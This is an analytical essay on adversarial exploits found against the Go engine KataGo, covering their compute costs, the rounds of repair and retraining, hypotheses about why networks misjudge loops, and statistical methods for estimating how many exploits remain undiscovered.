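Published estimates of the compute used for this attack, as a share of the compute used to train KataGo, vary. Wang and colleagues put it at 14 per cent, based on a training figure of 15,881 GPU-days that they describe as a lower bound. Tseng and colleagues later raised that figure to 21,681 GPU-days to account for the deeper search in KataGo's more recent training games, which lowers the share to 10 per cent. This latest estimate is preferable. A figure of about 8 per cent also appears, but it refers to the adversary after 1,206 GPU-days, measured against the older total. Measured against the newer total,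 that adversary's share is less than 6 per cent.

Once the exploit was known, using it took almost no resources. Without a computer's help, Kellin Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. The adversary also won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong engines, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs.

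### Exploits after KataGo trained on loops

From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the engine's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other arrangements of loops and the project added them. By May 2023 a KataGo network trained this way, using only 32 visits, won all 50 test games against the original adversary.

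Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had been trained on loops. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still used a loop, in a slightly different way. The original adversary had reached a higher win rate from scratch with less computation, so Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo would take too much computation to exploit.

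Tseng and colleagues could test that idea on a network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much training on loops. They attacked it in two ways. They started one run from an early snapshot of the original adversary, saved after 164 GPU-days, when it could beat the June 2022 network at one visit but did not yet use loops. They hoped that starting without a loop attack would encourage the new adversary to explore.

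The result was the gift attack, which won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones with a single move. KataGo then needs to recapture the capturing stone, but positional superko forbids this because it would restore the board to how it was before KataGo placed its stone. Without the recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life and KataGo's position collapses. Situational superko would allow the recapture.

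The mistake is hard to explain by a lack of information about the rules, because KataGo had trained with superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would have gained nothing even without superko.

The win rate falls sharply above about 1,024 visits, and Pelrine's attempts to copy the attack suggest why. He succeeded against KataGo at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the next few moves, which would reveal the danger. The number of those moves is small and fixed, so a deeper search soon reaches them. In a cyclic attack, KataGo may make the losing mistake almost any number of moves before the capture, so extra visits help much less.

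For the second run against the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues started from the May 2023 cyclic adversary and moved it on to newer KataGo networks as they came out. The result, which they called the continuous adversary, took another 1,098 GPU-days and won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer loops that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise. Pelrine found this attack the hardest to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits.

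In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May neither attack worked well. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days it won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. They named it the big adversary because its loop is longer and larger than the original's.

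The continuous and big adversaries had the same starting point, but the big adversary, which came later, took about a quarter as much compute and did better against a network with more loop training. This does not fit the idea that each round of loop training increases the compute needed to find the next exploit. The researchers think the continuous adversary trained slowly because its curriculum was long and because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. They do not conclude that KataGo had become easier to exploit. Pelrine's experience fits their explanation, since he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, when he copied the big adversary's approach against the December 2023 network.

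### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer needed to improve the engine as a whole, and could not devote much of its training to loops. Tseng and colleagues trained more heavily against the attack. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the network to beat that adversary. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated both steps until they had nine new victim networks and nine new adversaries.

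In each defence phase, 18 per cent of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The researchers chose this mix after trial runs in which too little self-play often damaged KataGo's ordinary game, while too much slowed its progress against the adversary. Although the final victim remained far stronger than any human, it was still weaker at ordinary play than the unrepaired June 2022 network, which won 66 per cent of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

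Each new victim, playing at 256 visits, soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. But it seldom won every game, even against an opponent with a fixed and very poor strategy.

The adversaries kept finding other loops. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed territory first and let KataGo invade, so that KataGo's stones formed the loop. The ninth adversary, a9, settled on a small diamond-shaped group, which KataGo surrounded with a square of stones. Against the final victim, a9 won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

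Tseng and colleagues tested whether such a victim would at least resist attackers that had not followed its training. They trained the two fresh adversaries mentioned earlier without using any of the intermediate victims or adversaries. One, the atari adversary, started from the same early non-loop snapshot as the gift attack and won with a loop of its own. ("Atari" is the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move.)

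This loop includes several *bamboo joints*, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap of one line between them. The opponent normally cannot cut a joint, because if it plays at one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays at the other. The adversary surrounds the loop, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and then threatens to cut a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move and loses the whole loop on the next turn. It should have captured one of the stones in atari.

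The other, the stall adversary, started from the original cyclic adversary. Both won most of their games at 512 visits but stopped improving before they could win most at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had some benefit.

These two adversaries and the gift adversary each used 600 visits when they beat KataGo at 512, but they did not win only because they searched more. When the researchers cut their search to 64 visits, the three still won between 55 and 91 per cent of their games, and with no search they won between 13 and 29 per cent.

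Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and training against them took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. One victim needed only 8 GPU-days to learn to beat the latest adversary, whereas every new adversary took at least 238. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack with little compute, and that the compute needed to find new attacks to train on limits this kind of defence. A defender who relies on this method must also supply the compute to find the attacks, while an attacker needs only one exploit that works, so the ratio does not mean that attackers are at a disadvantage.

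### Do repairs create new weaknesses?

If each repair introduced the next weakness, no exploit could be the last for an engine that people keep repairing. The ban on early passing shows that a repair can introduce the next weakness, but that ban was a rule written into the program, and most of KataGo's later repairs worked through training.

The gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network had only 4 visits, but older networks may still share the weakness. When Tseng and colleagues told KataGo's developer about the attack, he checked older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions it produced. He thinks it more likely that the adversary failed because it had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into those positions. The other explanation is that the weakness appeared later, perhaps through training on loops or through the new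 network design that KataGo adopted in 2023. Training a gift adversary against a network from before the first loop training would test this directly, but nobody appears to have done so.

There is clearer evidence that the weakness behind the later cyclic attacks existed before the latest repair. The big adversary trained only against the May 2024 network, but at 65,536 visits it also won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network, more than the continuous adversary that had trained against that network. In the nine rounds, each new adversary could usually beat all the earlier victims. The adversary a9, which had trained only against the nine-round victims, won 36 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

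So the repairs mostly failed to remove loop weaknesses that KataGo already had. This gives more hope of finding every weakness than if new ones kept appearing, but it also means that many variants can exist at once without being noticed.

Ordinary training can also change an engine's weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against two KataGo networks of different ages, each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, even when that network was the stronger of the two. A new exploit in a later network may therefore result from ordinary training rather than from a repair.

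### What the discoveries cost

The table's costs come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The total cost covers all the training behind an adversary, including that of any adversary it started from. The marginal cost leaves out the starting adversary's training. The dates are those of the victim networks.

| Date | Victim | Exploit | Class | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits) | Total GPU-days | Marginal GPU-days |
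|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Unrepaired | Pass attack | Early pass | 99.9% (no search) | 20 | 20 |
| June 2022 | With ban on early passing | Seki attack | Forced move | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| June 2022 | Unrepaired | Original cyclic | Loop | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 5 months of loop training | Retrained cyclic | Loop | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) | 3,378 | 1,155 |
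| December 2023 | 1 year of loop training | Gift | Superko gift | 91% (512) | 1,865 | 1,701 |
| December 2023 | 1 year of loop training | Continuous | Loop | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 1,098 |
| January 2024 | After nine rounds | a9 | Loop | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 1,005 |
| January 2024 | After nine rounds | Atari | Loop | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 1,237 |
| January 2024 | After nine rounds | Stall | Loop | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 2,434 | 211 |
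| May 2024 | 1.4 years of loop training | Big | Loop | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 293 |

Tseng and colleagues report that the gift run took an additional 1,697 GPU-days; the 1,701 in the table comes from subtracting rounded totals. The table omits the eight adversaries before a9, which all used loops and each took between 238 and 1,195 additional GPU-days.

The marginal computation is what the next exploit takes for someone who already has the earlier adversaries. The total is closer to what it takes from scratch, and can be much larger. The big adversary took 9 per cent as much computation as its victim in total, but less than 1 per cent at the margin.

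The last column is only weak evidence that new classes of exploit take more compute to find than variants of known ones. Among the exploits in the table that beat superhuman KataGo, the two that took the least compute, at 211 and 293 GPU-days, were new loops, whereas the original loop took 2,223 and the gift attack 1,701. The fairest comparison is between the gift and atari adversaries, because they started from the same snapshot and trained against victims with up to 512 visits. The gift adversary found a new class in 1,701 GPU-days, and the atari adversary found another loop in 1,237. That is a modest difference between two single runs against different victims, and it could easily be due to chance.

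Some of the difference also comes from how the training runs went rather than how hard the exploits were to find. Partway through its training, the gift adversary learned to drag out games with ko fights until they hit a move limit, at which point the training program scored the unfinished board. These long games used up computation, and more than half of the adversary's games ended this way before the researchers began to count them as losses. The runs also stopped for different reasons, some at a target win rate and others when money or patience ran low, so the figures do not all correspond to the same level of success.

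The figures in the table also leave out much of the effort. One adversary that started from KataGo's own weights made no visible progress in 50 million training steps, so it is not listed. The first of the nine attack runs used 703 GPU-days, which the researchers adjusted to 238 to correct for a poor configuration. The papers also omit the hours people spent designing curricula, watching the runs and studying the games. The sceptic's wager was about 50 researcher-years, and these figures cannot be converted into that unit.

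The marginal computation for all the adversaries, including the eight not listed, totals about 13,000 GPU-days, a little under a third of what was used to train the May 2024 network. With this computation, the researchers found two exploit classes that work against superhuman KataGo, the loop and the gift. After the original cyclic attack, 14 more adversaries used loops and only one used something else.

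That is weaker evidence than it looks that few other classes remain, because 13 of those 14 started from an adversary that already used loops and were likely to find more loops whether or not KataGo had other weaknesses. Three runs passed through the early snapshot that did not use loops: the original cyclic adversary, the atari adversary and the gift adversary. Two of them ended up using loops and one found a new class. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they do not suggest that new classes are very rare when the search starts from an adversary that does not use loops.

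### Since May 2024

The list of attacks on KataGo's standard networks ends with the big adversary. Tseng and colleagues also used a cyclic attack to beat an engine they had built on a different kind of network. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no new KataGo exploit. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still uses the original attack, which won more than 97 per cent of its games, as its example of how to beat KataGo. But players had found new loop positions before, and the search did not cover news reports or players' forums, where someone may have reported another exploit.

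In May 2024 the KataGo project began to release larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would first have had to adapt their software, so none of the experiments in the table tested the newer design. If nobody has published an exploit in two years, the reason may be that nobody was searching, and unless somebody was, the absence is little evidence that the newer networks are secure.

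## Whether knowing the cause of an exploit rules out others like it

Understanding an exploit's cause would be the best grounds for calling it the last, better than a lack of new ones. If researchers know why an exploit works, they may be able to correct the underlying fault and remove every variant at once, including those nobody has found.

A forum poster made a version of this argument in the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, when the cyclic attack was still new. The poster contrasted Go engines with image classifiers, which can learn to withstand one pattern of misleading noise and remain just as vulnerable to a slightly different one. The attacks on KataGo had so far fallen into clear categories, such as passing too early or misjudging loops, so an engine might learn the missing concepts one by one until nothing obvious was left. Its network would not have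 to be right about every position, because search could correct the remaining mistakes once its judgments were roughly right.

AlphaZero-style engines had earlier weaknesses in reading *ladders* and in playing the flying dagger, an intricate corner opening. In a ladder, one player chases a string diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move, and the outcome can depend on a stone in the far corner. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion to which Wu contributed, the attack team wrote that both weaknesses had once been widespread, but that targeted countermeasures now prevented players from using them to beat KataGo consistently.

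### Why a loop might confuse the network

The KataGo networks in these experiments were mainly convolutional. Each convolutional layer combines the information at every point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours, so information travels only one point per layer. To judge a long string of stones, the network has to relay information from stone to stone, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

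Wu thinks the network learned to count a string's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Suppose a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own to the north. It passes a count of four to the west. If the string has ends, the counts stop there and the total comes out right. In a loop, a count can keep travelling round and add the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then look as if it had twelve or eighteen, and the engine would leave it undefended.

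To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of the points it had already counted. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a set of connections and forget to record which points it has visited. Counting without this record uses less of the network's capacity, and training rarely penalises it. Wu estimates that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single eye, are very common, but a few layers are enough to process the whole loop.

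His best evidence comes from editing positions. When he cut the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. This held across many positions, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. The edits are good evidence that the closed loop causes the error, but weaker evidence that double counting is the reason, since any other procedure that fails on loops would give the same result.

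Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that his account was broadly right, but had no explicit confirmation. Nobody in the discussion could identify the procedure inside a network. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network mentioned a group that had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. In his later Go Magic interview, Wu said people were still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

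### The two-headed dragon

The interview gives a second example of a rule that fails on loops. An eye is *false* if the opponent can force its owner to fill it in. This happens when the eye is the last liberty of some of the stones around it, so the owner has to fill it to connect and save them. Players use the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

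The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon. Two strings of the same colour each border the same two eyes, and both eyes look false. An opposing stone in one eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both strings would still have the other eye as a liberty. The group is therefore alive. The strings and eyes form a loop, so checking each eye on its own gives the wrong answer.

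Here the false-eye rule makes a living group look dead, which is the opposite of the error from double counting liberties, where a weak group looks safe. "The engine misjudges loops" may therefore describe more than one fault, and correcting the liberty count might not change the false-eye rule. Wu says the two-headed dragon also fools people at first, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

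Engine developers seem to have known about this weakness before the attack. On the Life in 19x19 forum, in *Ars Technica article about go*, the user luigi quotes a post in which Wu recalls testing the engines ELF and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and finding that they had a lot of trouble with loops. Wu writes that such engines were already known to misjudge two-headed dragons often, and that the adversary was just the first program automated to play for these positions. He wrote this from memory after the attack.

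If Wu remembers correctly, people knew about the error for years without knowing that a weak player could win games with it. The next exploit may likewise use an oddity that somebody has already noticed. One candidate from the Go Magic interview is a shape in Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. The shape includes a string of more than a dozen stones in atari that the opponent cannot yet safely capture. Wu says that an engine trained only for normal play is "basically hopeless" at this problem, because the shape is so rare in ordinary games. As was true of loops until 2022, nobody seems to have shown that a weak player could steer KataGo into such a position.

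### Convolution

The independent engines Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo all badly misjudged the loop positions Wu tried on them. The attack team also pointed to a video in which two Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, appeared to make the same error. A fault shared by separately trained engines probably comes from something their designs have in common. These engines probably all used convolutional networks, and Wu's account suggests how convolution could produce the fault.

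Wu had added components to KataGo's network that gather information from the whole board within a single layer. These help with tasks such as estimating who is ahead or whether a ko in one corner affects a fight in another, but a summary of the whole board does not necessarily identify which stones belong to the same ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by building an engine that used a vision transformer instead. In this kind of network, every point on the board can draw directly on information from every other point, so nothing has to pass from neighbour to neighbour. They trained a 16-layer version from scratch through self-play, using a method similar to KataGo's. Training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of the compute used for KataGo's networks.

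The engine was strong but needed a lot of search. The team's web page *Vision transformer* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, about level with the strongest professionals. At 65,536 visits it beat Yilun Yang, a seven-dan professional, and split two games with Ryan Li, a four-dan. Li won the first with the flying dagger opening and lost the second after agreeing to avoid it. KataGo had overcome its weakness in that opening by training on hand-built positions. The new engine's training data did not include those positions, and the weakness seems to have come back.

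The transformer engine also had the loop weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained the original cyclic adversary against it for about 409 more GPU-days, and the resulting adversary won 78 per cent of its games when the engine had 65,536 visits. Even without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits, a setting well below the engine's full strength. That share is small, but the adversary had never played a transformer and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits, with a loop around a loosely built square.

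Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause. The experiment shows that an engine can have the loop weakness without convolution, but this is consistent with much of Wu's account. His reasons for expecting double counting were that it is simpler than correct counting and that loops are rare in training, and both could apply to a transformer. Wu had said before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that other designs might well fail too. The engine also learned only from its own games, so its defeat does not show how much a transformer would learn from added examples of loops.

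Combining convolutional and transformer blocks gave more encouraging results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in a network called ResTNet. They trained a ten-block version and a purely convolutional network of ten blocks on a million games by strong human players. On loops, ResTNet's mean squared error was 1.07, against 2.58 for the convolutional network. In 24 games supplied by Wang's team, what they call "attack probability" fell from 70 to 24 per cent.

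So the choice of network may affect how badly an engine misjudges loops, even if no network tried so far removes the error. But the adversary in the 24 games had trained against KataGo. One trained against ResTNet could look for the loops that ResTNet still misjudges. The repaired KataGo networks also did much better against old attacks than against new ones.

### Self-play

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate. If neither copy of the engine knows how to attack a loop, neither learns to defend one, and a faulty way of judging groups can persist indefinitely. The attack team had earlier noted that some specialists in systems with several learning agents consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players.

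Ju and colleagues' comparison complicates this explanation. Their convolutional network learned from human games, where the two players are different people, and still did badly on loops, so self-play is not necessary for the error. Large loops are rare in both human games and self-play, which fits Wu's emphasis on missing data. Self-play may still be one reason why an engine's training data lacks the loops it misjudges.

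A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a bad network design and bad training could work together. Suppose a network cannot represent loops in general. Training might teach it to treat loops in the top left corner as dangerous, and the adversary would then move to the top right. The network would learn to defend that corner and forget the first, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, however, the engine kept beating its earlier opponents. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from all the previous rounds. The engine accumulated defences against particular loops but never learned a general one.

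To test the self-play hypothesis directly, researchers would train two engines with the same kind of network and the same amount of computation. One would use ordinary self-play, and the other a method such as PSRO, which builds a population of strategies by repeatedly training new ones to beat mixtures of the old. Neither would receive hand-built loops. Researchers would then spend equal effort training new adversaries against each engine. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO, or the method used for Stratego, might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train the engine to resist them, but they did not try either method.

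If the second engine resisted attack, the reason might be the variety of its opponents, or only that they produced more loops for it to learn from. A third engine, trained by self-play with loops added by hand until there were as many as in the second engine's training, would help to separate these explanations. If the third engine failed where the second succeeded, variety would have contributed something beyond the extra loops.

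### Network size

The networks may also be too small. Wu expected that handling loops correctly would use more of the network's capacity, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that, under certain assumptions, a network needs more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all, by a factor of roughly the number of dimensions in the data. Their proof relies on isoperimetry, a geometric property of how the data is spread out. Naively applying the result to a board of 361 points would suggest that a robust Go network needs hundreds of times more parameters than one that merely plays well.

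This is speculation. "Smoothly" in the theorem means that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output, but in Go a single stone can change the correct evaluation from a win to a loss. Having many parameters is also only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so a network could have enough of them and still misjudge loops.

KataGo's May 2023 network was more resistant than its June 2022 network, but this could be because it was larger (60 blocks of layers rather than 40) or because it had also trained on loops. A fair test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same games and compare them on loops they had not seen.

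### How far added examples go

KataGo's developer, Wu, added loops to the training games before the cause was settled. This is a sensible repair if the main problem is that the network trains on too few of them. Two months after the change, Wu reported that the network's judgment of many of these positions had shifted dramatically. Its predictions were still improving from one network to the next, although some kinds of loop seemed harder to learn than others.

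The Go Magic interview describes a later stage of the same work. It has no date, but the interviewer places the attack research "a year or two ago". By then the added examples had corrected the network's errors in most loop positions, but Wu expected some failures to remain because the details of a fight can combine in so many ways. Two groups racing to capture each other may have few or many liberties and may share some of them. Their eyes may be large or small, a ko may be involved, and a third or fourth group may join in. With a large enough loop and the wrong combination of these details, the network still fails.

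Suppose there are ten such details with three possibilities each, which makes 59,049 combinations. In one week in 2026, volunteers uploaded about 408,000 training games to the KataGo project. If, say, 0.3 per cent of those games began from loop positions, the project would need about 48 weeks to start one game from each combination. The network does not have to train on every combination, because it can apply what it learns from one to others. But the repair removes the whole class only if the network does this reliably, and an adversary will search for cases where it does not.

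In many loop positions, search seems to make up for a network that is roughly right, as the forum poster expected. But the adversary trained against the May 2024 network still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits, which weakens the poster's argument.

### KataGo's transformer networks

KataGo itself has since begun moving to transformers. In May 2026, version 1.16.5 added experimental support for training them, but the engine could not run them until version 1.17.0, released on 29 July. The KataGo project described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, and on 25 August it announced that the first of them had joined its main training run. In mid-September it reported that training problems were probably still holding them back.

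These networks could help answer the question that Tseng and colleagues' engine left open. If their training data include the loop positions that KataGo has collected since 2022, they will show whether a strong transformer learns more from such examples than a convolutional network did. The project's announcements do not mention any test against adversaries, and a limited search of research papers found no attack on the new networks, so it is too early to call them either repaired or vulnerable.

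### What a known cause would justify

How much a known cause can rule out depends on how specific it is. If Wu is right that the network counts liberties twice on large loops, that is specific enough to test a repair. Researchers could take pairs of positions, one with a closed loop and one with the loop cut, and check that the repaired network evaluates both correctly, including for kinds of loop that were not in its training. If it passed, and new adversaries also failed to find a loop that beat it, there would be good reason to think that most variants were gone. KataGo's repairs have not met this standard, since networks that learned to resist known loops still lost to new ones.

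The broader explanation, that engines misjudge positions that rarely appear in their training games, is harder to dispute. It covers loops, two-headed dragons and the strange capturing race in problem 120, and it may cover the gift attack. But it doesn't identify which rare shapes need fixing. Anyone who accepts it should expect more weaknesses and has less reason to call any exploit the last.

The gift attack does not need a ring, so completely fixing the weakness behind the cyclic attack would not have prevented it. Someone who fully understood the cyclic attack in early 2023 would have had no grounds for ruling out the gift attack.

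## Estimating the undiscovered exploits from those already found

When no known cause rules out further exploits, one can try to estimate how many remain from the pattern of those already found. Ecologists similarly catch some of the insects in a forest, sort them by species and estimate how many species they missed, mainly from those they caught only once or twice. They have probably missed few if nearly every species turned up many times, but if many turned up only once, others have probably escaped by luck.

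*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same statistics to *fuzzing*, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any of them crashes another program. Each input corresponds to a captured insect. Its species is the path it takes through the tested program's code, together with whether it causes a crash. For Go, one can treat each successful adversary as an insect and its exploit class as the species.

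### The chance that the next find is new

Suppose a search has produced n finds, and each belongs to one class. Let f1 be the number of classes that appear exactly once among them, and f2 the number that appear exactly twice. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, puts the chance that the next find belongs to a new class at

f1 / n

To see why, set aside one find at a time. It would have been new to someone who had seen only the other n − 1 finds if its class appears nowhere else, and this is true of f1 of the n finds. If all the finds are independent draws from an unchanging population, the next draw should be new about as often. In symbols, if a find belongs to class i with probability p_i, the expected value of f1/n is

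Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Each term is the chance that n − 1 finds miss class i and the next one hits it.

Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 paths that had come up exactly once, so the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

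The fuzzer's display showed the time since it had last found a new path, which wrongly suggested that discoveries were speeding up. It read 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark, when new paths were still frequent, and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, when they had become rare. A single waiting time is mostly luck, so the time since the last exploit appeared is a poor basis for judging KataGo.

### A minimum for the total

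A 20 per cent chance of finding a new class could come from one undiscovered class or be spread over a thousand very rare ones, so the chance alone does not determine how many classes remain. For this reason, the statistician Anne Chao argued in 1984 for estimating only a lower bound on the total number of classes.

Her bound compares three expected counts. Let f0 be the number of classes that nobody has found yet. Then

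E[f0] = Σ (1 − p_i)^n

E[f1] = n Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

E[f2] = (n(n − 1)/2) Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^(n−2)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in the second line is no larger than the product of the sums in the other two. Rearranging gives

E[f0] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) · E[f1]² / (2 E[f2])

The two sides are equal when every class is equally easy to find. When some are much harder to find than others, the true number can be far above the bound.

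In practice one has only the observed counts, and f2 may be zero. The bias-corrected version, *Chao1*, avoids dividing by zero and is less likely to overshoot when the counts are small. If researchers have seen S classes so far, it estimates the total as

S + ((n − 1)/n) · f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

An estimate of a lower bound can still be too high. Twelve hours into Böhme's example, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice. His version of the formula, without the correction, gives a total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The inequality applies to average counts over independent draws, and the fuzzer's inputs were not independent.

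### Two teams

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two separate searches. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The following example for exploits is invented. Team A finds six exploit classes in an engine and team B finds five, of which three are also on A's list. A therefore found three-fifths of B's classes. If B's finds are a fair sample of everything there is to find, A has found about three-fifths of the total, which is then 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10. In general,

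N ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds

The teams have found eight of an estimated ten classes between them, so about two remain. If they had found only one class in common, the estimated total would have been 30.

The method underestimates the total when some exploits are easier than others for every team to find. Suppose an engine has ten classes of exploit, and each team finds each of the five easy ones with probability 0.9 and each of the five hard ones with probability 0.1. Each team finds five on average, and the two teams share about four. The formula then gives a total of about six, because both teams tend to find the same easy exploits, which makes their searches look nearly complete. If two teams deliberately avoided each other's exploits, they would share too few and the estimate would be too high.

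No two searches for exploits in KataGo are independent enough for this estimate, because the two teams that attacked it shared members and adversaries. Timbers and colleagues worked separately, but they attacked AlphaZero. The estimate would need two groups to attack the same unchanged network without seeing each other's results.

### The Go record, counted twice

The KataGo record is far too small and irregular for these formulas, but using it as an example shows what they depend on. The example counts each of ten adversaries as one find: the pass attack, the gift attack and eight that use loops (the original, the May 2023 version, continuous, big, a9, atari, stall and the one trained against the vision transformer).

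The exploits found so far fall into three classes. The loop appears eight times, and the pass and gift attacks once each, so two classes appear exactly once (f1 = 2) and none exactly twice (f2 = 0). Good–Turing estimates a 2/10 = 0.2 chance that the next successful adversary will use a new class. Chao1 estimates a total of 3 + 0.9 × (2 × 1)/2 = 3.9 classes, so about one is undiscovered.

All ten finds are different when counted by variant, so f1 = 10. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 1 that the next find will be new, and Chao1 gives an estimate of 10 + 0.9 × (10 × 9)/2 = 50.5 variants. That estimate contains almost no information about KataGo, because the formula reduces to n + (n − 1)²/2 for any n finds that are all different. Twenty different finds would give 200.5 for any engine, so the estimate depends only on how many adversaries researchers have trained.

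Even if everyone counts exploits by class, small decisions about what to include make a large difference to the estimate. One could leave out the pass attack because it beats only an engine with little or no search. One could also add the seki attack as a fourth class, although it works only against an engine forbidden to pass early.

| Counting rule | Finds | Kinds seen | Kinds seen once | Chance that the next find is new | Chao1 total |
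|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By class | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| By class, without the pass attack | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| By class, with the seki attack | 11 | 4 | 3 | 0.27 | 6.7 |
| By variant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 50.5 |

The estimated number of missing classes could range from zero, if the pass attack is left out, to almost three, if the seki attack is added. Chance adds to the uncertainty. If two new classes in ten finds are treated as a simple proportion, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent.

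Dividing f1 by search effort instead of by the number of finds gives the *residual discovery rate*, the expected number of new exploit classes per further unit of effort. Training the ten adversaries and the eight intermediate ones that led to a9 took about 13,500 GPU-days, so with f1 = 2 the rate is about one new class per 6,700 GPU-days. Fuzzers can use the same rate to decide when to stop. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping once a search finds fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A fuzzer produces enough finds to measure such a rate, but the Go estimate is based on just two events.

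### Adversaries that start from other adversaries

Both formulas assume each discovery is an independent draw. But six of the eight loop adversaries started from an adversary that already used loops, so the estimate of 0.2 is too low for anyone who plans to start without a loop attack.

A rough correction is to count only the four adversaries that did start that way: the pass attack, the original cyclic attack, the gift attack and the atari adversary. The loop appears twice among them and the other two classes once each. Good–Turing then gives a probability of 0.5 that the next run finds a new class, while the Chao1 estimate of the total barely changes, at 3.4 classes. The four runs took about 5,200 GPU-days, so the residual discovery rate rises to one new class per 2,600 GPU-days. Half of that rate comes from the pass attack, which hardly matters to an engine that searches.

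A related problem arises with greybox fuzzers, which keep each input that reaches new code and alter it to create further inputs. Because earlier finds affect what the fuzzer tries next, the chance of discovering a particular bug rises during the search, and an estimate of that chance based on the whole history tends to be too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this error *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Loop attacks on KataGo show a similar effect, since those that started from an earlier loop attack took much less additional compute than the original.

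One of the corrections for fuzzers, the Mean Local estimator, keeps a separate record for each starting input. It calculates f1/n for each input and weights the result by how likely the fuzzer is to start from that input next. If a starting input with n finds has no singletons, the method uses 1/(n + 2) instead of zero.

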